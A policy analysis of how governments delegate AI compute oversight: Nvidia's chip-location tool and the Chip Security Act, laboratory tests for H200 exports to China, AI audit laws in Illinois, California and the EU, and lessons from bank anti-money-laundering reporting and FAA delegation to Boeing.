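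The announcement covers the requirement in one sentence, without giving a start date or specifying whether a neocloud has to enrol chips it already owns. Nvidia has not disclosed an enforcement procedure or any penalty, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. It presumably has one effective sanction, refusing a customer's next order. But the requirement is only company policy, and Nvidia could easily relax it.

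Nvidia said the tool covered more than 100,000 chips. The first gigawatt of the planned campus in Abu Dhabi could power about 14 times as many H100s. The requirement should raise the number of chips covered, but mostly among companies that actually run data centres. A shell company that imports chips to resell them would not install monitoring software first. To catch such a company, Nvidia would have to treat a delivered chip that never enrols as a warning sign and track which buyer received each chip by serial number, including chips delivered inside another company's servers.

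Some honest companies seem willing to accept location reporting. International Computer Concepts, an Illinois firm that sells Nvidia hardware, has set up its Asia-Pacific hub in Malaysia. Its sales chief, Richard Rudometkin, said the firm would adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approval for chips (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). But he feared that the November export rules as a whole could end up "vilifying an entire region" where his customers had already passed background checks.

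### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon turn this sort of tracking into a legal duty. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group that included John Moolenaar introduced a version in the House. That July the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that the government explore location verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026. Asianet Newsable describes its three main parts:

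- The Commerce Department would have to require a mechanism for verifying that advanced chips have not gone to unauthorised places.
- Chip manufacturers would have to report credible information about possible diversion.
- Commerce would have to study further safeguards against misuse, theft and unauthorised transfer.

The first part is less strict than the bill's reputation suggests. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, under which a "chip security mechanism" can be software, firmware, hardware, a physical measure, or periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site. Commerce would choose among these options, so it could satisfy the Act without any chip sending a signal.

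The mechanism would have to allow, "to the maximum extent practicable", "reliable verification" of whether somebody had illegally diverted the chip. Commerce would have a year to impose the requirement, up from 180 days in the original bill, and would have to use techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the date the Act became law. Read literally, this limits the first requirement to techniques that already exist by then. Fleet Intelligence would be the obvious candidate for Nvidia's chips, and if Commerce chose it, Nvidia would have set much of the standard that it has to meet.

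Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, sensibly objects to the word "periodic". A data centre that knows when auditors are coming can move or borrow machines before they arrive, and the text does not require surprise visits. Commerce could fix this when it writes the detailed rules. Rehman also thinks a year is far too long given how quickly AI is advancing, though the year is a maximum and Commerce could move faster.

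The duty to report, like the one in the 2024 proposal for cloud companies, would give a manufacturer an incentive to know little. Compulsory tracking would reduce this problem if the manufacturer receives the results. If the results stay with the customer, the manufacturer may have little to report.

Congress has considered the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The Senate's text included the Chip Security Act, and the White House had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last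 lawmaker whose consent the Act's supporters needed, agreed to include it in the final package, people familiar with the talks told Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland. They said the text had changed very little.

The negotiators had not released the final wording by then, and both chambers still had to pass the package and the president had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for about half a century, so the package will probably become law. Eastland describes the requirement as one for "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which suggests that Commerce could still choose a weaker option.

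### What the industry said before

In a July 2025 letter, the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other trade groups asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements and called for a full review of technical feasibility first. Eastland recalls that Nvidia and other members of an industry group described chip tracking as untested and possibly infeasible. Five months after the letter, Nvidia announced the software it now intends to make compulsory.

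The industry's two positions don't flatly contradict each other, though this looks bad for the industry and some of the earlier resistance was surely about sales. A cooperative customer can easily list its chips and IP addresses, but it is much harder to prove where a chip is when its owner is trying to deceive you. Nvidia's published documents do not show that Fleet Intelligence can do this. Nvidia has shown that large-scale inventory reporting is feasible, and such reporting is one of the options that would be acceptable under the Act. It is still unclear whether location checks can work against a capable smuggler, so the trade groups' request for a feasibility review was reasonable on that point. The request would have been more persuasive if the companies had offered to run the tests themselves.

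### Security, privacy and trust abroad

Chinese officials raised questions about the security of Nvidia's chips in 2025, after the Chip Security Act was introduced. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no "kill switches" or backdoors and argued that both were bad ideas. Delay-based verification needs neither, as Transformer notes, and the Act did not require them. Fleet Intelligence also cannot disable chips, so Nvidia could not switch off one it saw running in China. Beijing has since denounced the Act and two related export control bills as attempts to turn trade and technology into weapons.

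The technical reply addresses only part of the Chinese complaint. A foreign government can accept that today's software is harmless and still dislike an American company keeping a list of the AI chips on its territory. The list would also be valuable to a hacker. A data centre that keeps its machines off the public internet for security would have to open a connection to use either Fleet Intelligence or a landmark server.

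Customers have a more ordinary worry about privacy. A landmark server needs only a signed reply, which reveals nothing about the work the chip is doing. Fleet Intelligence collects far more, including how busy the chips are and how much data passes between them. These are among the measurements that Heim and colleagues proposed using to tell a training run from other work. Nvidia cannot read a customer's code this way, but it might be able to tell when a neocloud's tenant has started training a large model. Nvidia also runs a cloud service with hundreds of thousands of chips, so some of the companies sending it this information are competitors. If the purpose is only to stop smuggling, a tool that sent only serial numbers and signed replies would be enough, and much less intrusive.

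The commercial objection to tracking is that it could drive foreign buyers to Huawei. When Transformer reported this objection in 2025, Chinese chips were still far behind in quality and quantity, and a neocloud in Malaysia that wants Nvidia's hardware may consider serial number checks a minor burden. The objection is stronger for governments planning a national computing centre that will run for decades, because they may care less about today's performance than about who will control the software in 2035.

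In 2025, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argued that location checks make sense only if Washington wants to keep chips from China, and he thought this might not last. The administration approved H200 sales to China that December. A year later the situation had changed again, with a rule against remote access in force and Nvidia saying it had stopped selling licensed H200s to China.

### How the purpose could widen

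Several parties could later repurpose a system built to find smuggled chips. Nvidia, for example, can change the software and the terms on which it supplies chips. Because the agent's code is public, customers could notice if it began to collect new data, but that would not help them much if they had to accept the change to get their next order.

BIS could go further without a new law. It reviews licences for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries case by case, and it could make regular Fleet Intelligence reports a condition of approval. It could then ask operators to name the tenant using each chip, since the limit on renting to Chinese companies depends on who the tenant is. A host government could demand the same reports for other purposes, such as taxing data centres or watching a political opponent's cloud account. Congress could build on the study of further safeguards, which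 might recommend chips that stop working outside an approved country. Nvidia has promised that its chips have no kill switch, but it would have to add one if a law required it.

The legal barriers to most of this are low. The clearest is the wording of the Act, which, at least in the committee's version, directs Commerce to require a mechanism for verifying illegal diversion. A rule forcing chips to report what kind of model they were training would be hard to justify on that basis. But the clause restricts only what Commerce can order under the Act, not what Nvidia collects by contract, and BIS could still rely on its other powers, which the courts rarely review.

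The Fourth Amendment offers foreign neoclouds little help because, on Lu's reading, it probably does not cover ordinary business records. Their best protection may be contracts with Nvidia that restrict the use of their data, but most neoclouds probably lack the bargaining power to negotiate such terms. Congress could instead bar the use of location records for anything except export enforcement and set a date by which Nvidia and BIS must delete them.

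## Independent auditors and testing laboratories

Nvidia, TSMC and the cloud companies make money from the customers they are supposed to check. Governments have also begun to rely on outside laboratories and auditors that sell only testing or auditing. In January 2026 the United States made a laboratory test a condition of selling certain AI chips to China, and from 2028 Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an auditor every year. A laboratory can measure a chip, but an auditor has to judge how well a company manages its risks, and is usually paid by that company.

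### The laboratory test for H200 sales to China

Until January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refused by default to license sales of advanced AI chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, and AMD's MI325X both qualify. BIS still refuses by default to license sales of more powerful chips, or sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries.

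A laboratory has to review every shipment before it leaves the United States. It confirms that the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and speed of connection to other chips are no higher than the exporter stated in its licence application. The exporter then sends the laboratory's certificate to BIS.

The laboratory can test a representative sample that it chooses from each batch. BIS set no sample size, which matters if someone mixed a few stronger chips into a shipment. If 1% of a large batch were stronger than declared, a laboratory would have to test about 300 chips at random to have a 95% chance of finding one, by the same arithmetic as for missing servers. A small sample is enough to catch a batch in which every chip has the wrong specifications. But a manufacturer could sell a powerful chip with software that holds it below the limit. The laboratory might measure that chip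 correctly, and the buyer might later remove the software. BIS does require exporters to explain any change to a chip model's specifications since its launch.

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and not be controlled by a company from a restricted country. It cannot own a stake in the exporter, the buyer or any other party to the sale, or gain anything from the export apart from its fee. The exporter chooses the laboratory and gives BIS the laboratory's name and address. The exporter presumably also pays the fee, though the rule does not specify who does. BIS vets chip packaging firms in advance, but not laboratories.

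BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. An exporter using that laboratory then loses access to case-by-case review until it names another, so exporters have some reason to avoid careless laboratories. But exporters may also stop hiring a laboratory that often rejects shipments.

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to enter the United States for testing before they can go to China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the government raised tariffs on chips with the same performance thresholds alongside the new policy. The testing requirement may therefore have helped the government collect tariffs as well as information.

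### What the laboratory cannot confirm

In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security said the tests would verify the product's "performance and security". The rule gives the laboratory only the performance part. Most of the other conditions depend on what the exporter certifies or what the buyer tells it:

- Sales to China will not delay orders from American customers or take up foundry capacity that those customers need.
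- The total computing power of the chips sent to China is no more than half of what American customers have received in the same model.
- The buyer is not a military user and will not give military users or listed companies remote access.
- The buyer has described its physical security and its KYC procedures.
- The exporter has listed the intended cloud users from China and six other countries.
- Cloud customers will not pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission.

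BIS could check some of these against business records. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, for example, it could send up to 500,000 to China, and its sales records would show whether it had stayed within the limit. The buyer's customer checks are much harder to verify. The exporter obtains a description of them and forwards it to BIS, but a buyer can describe its checks well without carrying them out properly. BIS promised to routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but did not explain how it would do this inside a Chinese data centre.

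Nvidia publishes the H200's specifications and sells the chip around the world, so the laboratory tests the facts that BIS had least reason to doubt. Critics of the policy worried about who would use the chips in China, and the evidence on that comes from the buyers.

BIS expected to receive about 100 more licence applications a year. But *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) noted that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, was already saying that China was "rejecting" the H200. By December 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped selling licensed H200s to China. It is unclear how many shipments the laboratories tested before then, so there is little evidence about how well they test.

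### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois is the only US state that requires an independent audit of large AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

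The developer counts its own operations. A cloud provider's billing records could help confirm the figure, but the Act does not require anyone to compare the two. A developer that wrongly claimed to be below the threshold would never hire an auditor who might discover the mistake.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's safety requirements. The main requirement is to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The framework has to cover ten subjects, such as cybersecurity and the use of outside evaluators, but the developer decides what counts as dangerous and what to do about it. The auditor therefore mostly checks whether the developer has kept its own promises, and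 a developer that promises less will find the audit easier to pass.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see all the material reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read it on site, restrict note-taking and forbid copies. These precautions make sense for documents that would help someone steal a model, though an auditor without notes may struggle to defend a critical finding later.

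The developer has 30 days after receiving the audit report to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and it sends the redacted copy to Illinois's emergency management agency and Attorney General. If they ask to see the report, they get only a redacted version. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the Attorney General read the unredacted report on request, according to the bill summary on LegiPlex. Without that access, Illinois officials will have a harder time judging whether a developer removed a trade secret or an embarrassing finding.

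A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Only the Attorney General can sue. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, even the higher fine is 0.03% of a year's sales. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who does a poor job.

### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate auditors but do not require any developer to hire one.

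SB 813, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". The agency will consider their technical skill and their independence from the companies they assess, which may pay them at market rates. Designated auditors will report to the agency and the legislature each year on their methods and funding, but not on their findings about particular developers. The agency must also set procedures for suspending or removing auditors. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the bill a voluntary framework.

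From 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone who sells audits of AI companies' compliance with state law to join a public register. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors cannot assess systems they helped to build, or assign staff to audit work those staff were responsible for at the developer within the past year. The auditor gives its report to the audited company and keeps the supporting documents for ten years. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration and be referred to the Attorney General, but first gets a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

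The legislature weakened one of the protections before passing the law. An earlier version banned auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bans them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit, so they could apply to the developer as soon as their work on it ends. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own independence rules instead.

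Neither law has a compute threshold. Illinois's first audits could start on the day of California's deadline for publishing its criteria, and a year before California's register becomes compulsory, so Illinois developers will probably have to choose their first auditors without much help from California.

BSA, a software industry group, objected that SB 813 was premature because California had not yet decided which uses of AI needed an audit or what an audit should examine. It worried that the state would favour particular methods before anyone knew which worked best. This concern is reasonable for detailed testing standards, but much less so for basic rules on conflicts of interest, which a new profession needs before it has many clients. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the laws were a first step towards audit requirements and that 2027 would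 be "the year of the AI audit".

### The White House Accord

In September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and promised to work with outside auditors. No federal law requires them to do so, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary.

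Under the accord quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company is supposed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, and work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The companies will also meet to agree on standards, and they accept that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

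Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government will not appoint a common auditor and that the Accord does not prescribe a testing method. The Accord also sets no compute threshold and no penalty. The public might not be able to tell whether a company hired a demanding auditor and gave it full access or hired a lenient one for a week.

Illinois's Act could give these promises a little legal force because it bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A signatory that falsely claimed to have independent audits could be breaking that rule. Nvidia's signature is limited in scope because the Accord covers the models that companies train and deploy and does not mention checking who buys their chips.

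### The European Commission's own powers

The European Union gives a public authority the main enforcement job. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of training a model with more than 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model itself and, since August 2026, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

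The EU threshold is a tenth of the Illinois one. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, a developer with 10,000 H100s would reach the EU threshold in about a month and the Illinois one in almost ten months. A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million in the EU, a hundred times the Illinois maximum for a repeat violation.

The table compares the five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Threshold | Who chooses and pays the checker | What the checker can inspect | Who reads the results | Sanction |
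|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Developer | Material reasonably necessary for the audit | Developer sees everything; the state and public see a redacted report | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million, for the developer |
| California SB 813 | None, and no duty to have an audit | Client, if it wants an assessment | Whatever the client agrees to | Client; the state sees a report on the auditor's methods | Auditor can lose its designation |
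| California AB 1405 | None, and no duty to have an audit | Normally the audited company | No general right of access | Audited company | Auditor can lose its registration |
| White House Accord | None; six companies signed | Company chooses and presumably pays | Whatever the company allows | Board committee | None |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Commission does the checking or appoints experts | Documents and the model | Commission | Fines of up to 3% of turnover for the developer |

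All five mainly cover developers' safety practices and give governments little information about how anyone uses chips. Illinois and the EU use compute to help decide which developers are covered, but it is not the main subject of the checks. An Illinois auditor could honestly give a clean report to a developer that had rented spare chips to a company on the Entity List, because export compliance is outside the audit's scope.

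### Skill and dependence

The best argument for private auditors is that governments do not have enough people who understand advanced AI. Illinois put its emergency management agency in charge of the Act, and that agency is unlikely to employ many people who can tell whether a developer has tested a model properly. An audit firm can pay higher salaries, work for several developers and learn from comparing them. Even regulating auditors is expensive. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports that the Government Operations Agency estimated the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, though that version mainly required the agency to enrol auditors and take complaints about them.

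But very few developers are large enough to need these audits, so each is an important client. If six developers were split equally among three specialist firms, a firm that lost one client would lose half its business in this market. Illinois does not let a developer link the fee to this year's findings, but the Act does not stop the developer from choosing another auditor next year, and the current auditor would know that without being told.

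Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest, because the companies whose bonds they graded paid them. The same conflict has a longer history in aircraft certification, where manufacturers' own employees do some of the regulator's checks.

Dependence on the company under review is a bigger problem with AI auditors than with the laboratories that test H200 chips. If a laboratory certifies a false total processing performance (TPP) figure, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can buy the same chip and measure it again. An auditor's finding that a developer "substantially complied" with its framework is a judgement with which another honest auditor might disagree, and the developer controls most of the evidence an outsider would need to prove it wrong.

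An audit's value also depends on its depth. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four levels of assurance, from time-limited reviews to continuous checks meant to work even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor. An annual Illinois audit would probably be near the lower end, especially if the auditor could not take notes freely.

### Other ways to choose and pay auditors

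The state could choose the auditor and pay it from a common fund. Good evidence for this comes from outside AI. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a similar arrangement for factory pollution audits. Factories normally hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. Auditors in this group became about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

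Illinois is already set to make large developers pay a share of what it costs the state to administer the Act, so legislators could add audit fees to that charge and let the agency assign the auditors. Developers would object to opening their most sensitive files to a firm they had not chosen, but the state could let them reject a candidate with a real conflict of interest.

The Gujarat results may not carry over completely to AI. Gujarat had hundreds of factories, and a second team could measure the same chimney again. With half a dozen AI developers and a few qualified audit firms, auditors and developers would soon all know each other, and many auditors would be former or future employees of the companies they examined. A second team could still rerun some of a developer's safety tests, which would be the closest equivalent to a repeat chimney measurement.

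The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. This lets it use private expertise without letting the developer decide whether the auditor is hired again. The Commission still needs enough expert staff of its own to choose suitable evaluators and understand their findings.

Accreditation, the approach in SB 813, would keep out unqualified firms and let a regulator revoke the accreditation of bad ones. It works only if someone outside the firm examines its independence. A 2025 version of the bill would have had applicants audit their own independence from industry, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The final law leaves the decision to the state agency, but also requires it to set up working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know a great deal about testing models, but they would help choose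 the standards for the people who test their own companies' models.

An earlier version of the same bill, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have required courts to presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if a state-designated private body had certified the model that caused the harm. The person suing could have tried to prove otherwise. Many developers would have wanted that protection, but it would also have given them a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Under the enacted law, a court can consider an audit as evidence without having to accept its conclusion.

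Lawmakers could instead make auditors liable when they negligently miss a serious problem. This would give audit firms a reason to resist pressure from clients and give their insurers a reason to check their work. But a small specialist firm could not cover a $1 billion disaster, and unlimited liability might leave only the big accounting firms willing to do audits. Capping each firm's liability according to its insurance coverage would be more practical, though the developer or the victims would then bear most of the loss from such a disaster.

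## What banking and aviation show about long-running delegation

Packaging firms have been able to vouch for chip designs only since January 2025, and most overseas data centres had little reason to ask who was behind their customers until November 2026. Nobody can know yet what these arrangements will look like after 20 years. But American banks have reported on their customers since the 1970s, and employees of aircraft manufacturers have approved aircraft on the government's behalf for even longer.

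Banking is the usual model for compute oversight. Egan and Heim based their cloud scheme on it, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* cites banks' identity checks as a precedent for having compute providers check AI developers. Banks have shown that companies can run checks on a huge scale, but it is harder to say whether the checks are worth their cost.

### What banks have to do

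The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and later laws require banks, casinos, money transfer firms and other financial businesses to help the government find criminals' money. A bank has to verify a customer's identity when it opens an account. It also has to monitor the account afterwards, because a customer who seemed to be a small bakery may later move millions of dollars a month. Each bank needs written procedures, a compliance officer, staff training and independent tests of whether these measures work. An April 2026 proposal would keep these basic duties, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*.

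Banks report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), an office of the Treasury. If a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, the bank files a currency transaction report, even if it suspects nothing. Suspicious activity reports (SARs) require judgement. A bank must generally file one on a transaction of $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" a link to certain kinds of illegal activity, as Mondaq's *FinCEN Publishes FAQs To Reduce Certain Compliance Burdens Associated With SAR Filings* explains. This is a lower standard than "knowledge" in the EAR, which requires at least awareness of a high probability. The bank must not tell the customer that it has filed a SAR.

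### How many reports anyone uses

Financial businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). They also filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports. FinCEN does not report what share of the SARs anyone read.

Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) searched the collection in 94% of their cases that year, and in 88.6% of the cases they opened, the main suspect was linked to at least one filing. But only 11.7% of their cases began with a filing. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, estimates that the IRS opened 2,631 investigations in 2025, which would mean that about 310 began with a filing, about 275 of them with a SAR. That is roughly one case for every 17,000 SARs, although the IRS is only one of hundreds of agencies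 with access to them.

The 88.6% figure overstates how much the reports help, since investigators would have found many of those suspects anyway and then looked up their names, while the 11.7% figure understates it, because a report that did not start a case may still supply an account number that investigators need to finish it. In a FinCEN survey, 91% of the users who replied said the data had revealed something they did not know, though FinCEN warns that the low response rate may make the results less useful.

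Investigators seem to use only a small share of cash reports. GAO counted about 167 million of them from 2014 to 2023, and law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% in FinCEN's search portal, according to RegReport's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). The $10,000 threshold has not changed since 1972. If the Treasury had raised it with inflation, it would have been $72,880 by 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90% fewer reports each year since 2014. A threshold of 10^26 operations would similarly cover more developers as compute gets cheaper. The unchanged cash threshold suggests that governments may not keep a compute threshold up to date either.

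The best evidence that banks add capacity comes from searches for particular suspects. In the 2025 fiscal year, law enforcement agencies asked financial institutions, through FinCEN, about 6,883 people and organisations suspected of money laundering or terrorism, and received 64,259 positive responses. No agency could itself have searched the records of thousands of banks. US law also lets registered institutions share information with each other about possible money laundering, and more than 7,200 have signed up. Cloud companies could use a similar permission to catch a developer that splits its work among several of them.

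### Why banks report too much and refuse whole groups

A bank that files an unnecessary SAR loses some staff time, but one that misses a money launderer may face a large penalty. Suppose a report costs $200 to prepare, and failing to file a justified one costs the bank $200,000 on average. The bank then saves money by filing whenever it thinks the chance of a crime is more than

200 / 200,000 = 0.1%.

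For transactions just above that line, 999 of every 1,000 reports will concern innocent customers. The numbers are invented, but any large gap between the two costs has the same effect. People in the industry call it defensive reporting when a bank files to avoid blame but has little useful information to pass on. Investigators bear much of the burden, because they have to find the useful reports among the rest.

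The totals do not distinguish defensive SARs from others, and some of the recent growth may reflect more fraud. But regulators have started telling banks to do less. In October 2025, FinCEN and the bank regulators advised that banks need not file a SAR just because a transaction is close to $10,000. Ballard Spahr's *Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025) describes banks spending heavily to meet supervisors' expectations even where the law did not strictly require it.

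FinCEN (2026) proposed a bigger change in April. If a bank had properly established its anti-money-laundering programme, regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious failures in running it, and would have to consult FinCEN before taking some of those actions. This should reduce defensive reporting, but it would also reduce the pressure on banks to follow the procedures they have on paper.

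Filing a suspicious activity report (SAR) does not protect a bank from what the customer does next, so some banks close the customer's account. They may also turn away an entire group, such as money transfer firms or charities working in war zones, because checking each one would cost more than the account earns. This practice, called de-risking, can make sense for the bank, but honest customers lose their accounts because of the category they belong to, and some of their money moves to places where nobody monitors it.

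De-risking is now part of a wider political argument about "debanking". In October 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, accused nine large banks of discriminating against lawful customers after reviewing 100,000 complaints (Johnson, 2026, *TD, BMO among nine banks named in U.S. banking discrimination report*). The review followed an order from President Trump against refusing people because of their political or religious beliefs, so it is weak evidence of how often banks refused customers for fear of money laundering penalties.

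Customers may struggle to find out why a bank closed their account. In September 2026, regulators clarified that a bank may tell a customer it closed an account over suspicious activity, as long as it does not reveal the existence of a suspicious activity report (National Law Review, *Federal Agencies Clarify What Banks May Tell Customers and Other Third Parties*).

Chip sellers that tell data centres to drop all their Chinese customers have the same motive as banks that de-risk, but fewer alternatives. A bank with doubts about a customer can often file a suspicious activity report and keep the account open, while a chip seller that cannot resolve its doubts has to refuse the sale or apply for a licence.

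### How the government punished TD Bank

In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money. *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (IRS, 2024) gives the Justice Department's account. Senior executives had enforced a "flat cost paradigm", which kept the budget from growing from year to year even as profits and risks grew. From January 2018 to April 2024, the bank failed to monitor 92% of its transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts, and one network gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000.

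The bank's regulators and its own auditors had repeatedly raised concerns about its monitoring, and in 2013 FinCEN fined it for failing to report suspicious transactions connected with a Ponzi scheme. The authorities therefore knew about the bank's problems long before they punished it severely.

When they did, four of them acted at once.

| Authority | Payment | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | $1.43 billion fine and $452 million forfeiture | Five years' probation and a monitor for three years |
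| FinCEN | $1.3 billion | A monitor for four years, a search for missed SARs and a review of which staff were responsible |
| OCC | $450 million | A cap on the bank's assets and limits on new branches and products |
| Federal Reserve | $123.5 million | An order to correct the bank's controls |

The payments overlap because the authorities credited the bank for some of what it paid to the others. The Justice Department put the total at about $3 billion.

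The asset cap may have been a better sanction than the fines. The OCC (2024) barred TD's American banks from holding more total assets than they held on 30 September 2024 while its order is in force. If the banks miss the deadlines for repairs, the OCC can make them cut their assets by up to 7%, and by up to another 7% for each further year. The board also has to justify its spending on repairs before it pays a dividend. A regulator can credibly threaten an asset cap because it stops a bank from growing but lets it stay open.

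BIS has nothing quite like it for a company such as Nvidia, which can absorb a fine and is very unlikely to lose all its export privileges. BIS could try something similar through licences, for example by capping a careless seller's licensed sales at last year's volume, but that would not affect sales that need no licence.

TD was still making repairs two years later. It spent $561 million on them in fiscal 2026 and expected to spend at least $350 million more the following year (MarketBeat, *What Toronto Dominion Bank (TD) Said on Its Q4 Earnings Call*). It still had to finish its customer checks and its search for missed reports, and a monitor had yet to give its view. Investors have also sued, and in October 2026 a federal judge let most of their claims go ahead, including that TD had played down its problems (Price, 2026, *TD Bank Must Face Bulk Of Investors' AML Penalties Suit*).

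That same month, the authorities imposed penalties of more than $1.21 billion on Bank of America. The bank had expected more sensitive monitoring settings to double its investigations and require about 750 more people. FinCEN found that the bank had probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars in compliance costs. Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026) advises other banks to match their monitoring to risk rather than to staff numbers.

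### New duties for banks, and how chip sellers differ

Fear of penalties has changed what banks report and whom they serve, and the government has kept adding to their duties. Congress added terrorism after the September 2001 attacks, and in notices during the 2025 fiscal year FinCEN asked banks to look out for Iranian oil smuggling, fentanyl and sextortion. Some investment advisers will have to file SARs from January 2028, according to Katten's *FinCEN Finalizes 2028 Compliance Date For Adviser AML Programs* (2026). Each new duty costs the government little because the banks pay for the staff and software.

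According to Coin Center, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, some members of Congress allege that FinCEN and the FBI informally gave banks broad descriptions of customers to search for and report. If so, the banks were searching at the government's request rather than just reporting what they noticed, and a court might treat them as government agents. Lu's argument that cloud companies could lawfully report training runs depends on the same distinction.

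Banks can monitor their customers much more easily than chip sellers can. A bank sees a customer's payments month after month and can stop them. A chip seller cannot monitor its chips after delivery unless the buyer allows visits or installs tracking software. A cloud company is more like a bank, since it can measure a customer's use and cut off access, but chip-hours reveal less about a customer's purpose than payments to named people do.

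Regulators can also restrict or revoke a bank's charter, and examiners inspect banks regularly. A neocloud in Malaysia has no charter from the US government, and BIS has few staff to inspect it.

### How aircraft makers certify their own aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of a new type of airliner, and each aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate before it can fly passengers. The FAA has never had enough engineers to do all of this work, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to do much of it.

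For decades the FAA appointed these employees individually, and they answered to FAA engineers for that part of their work. In 2009 the agency gave Boeing an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which covers a whole unit within the company. Boeing chose and managed the unit's members. According to AVweb's *FAA Grants Boeing More Autonomy On Certification*, these members could oversee tests and certify new designs, while a new FAA office reviewed Boeing's reports and audited its inspections.

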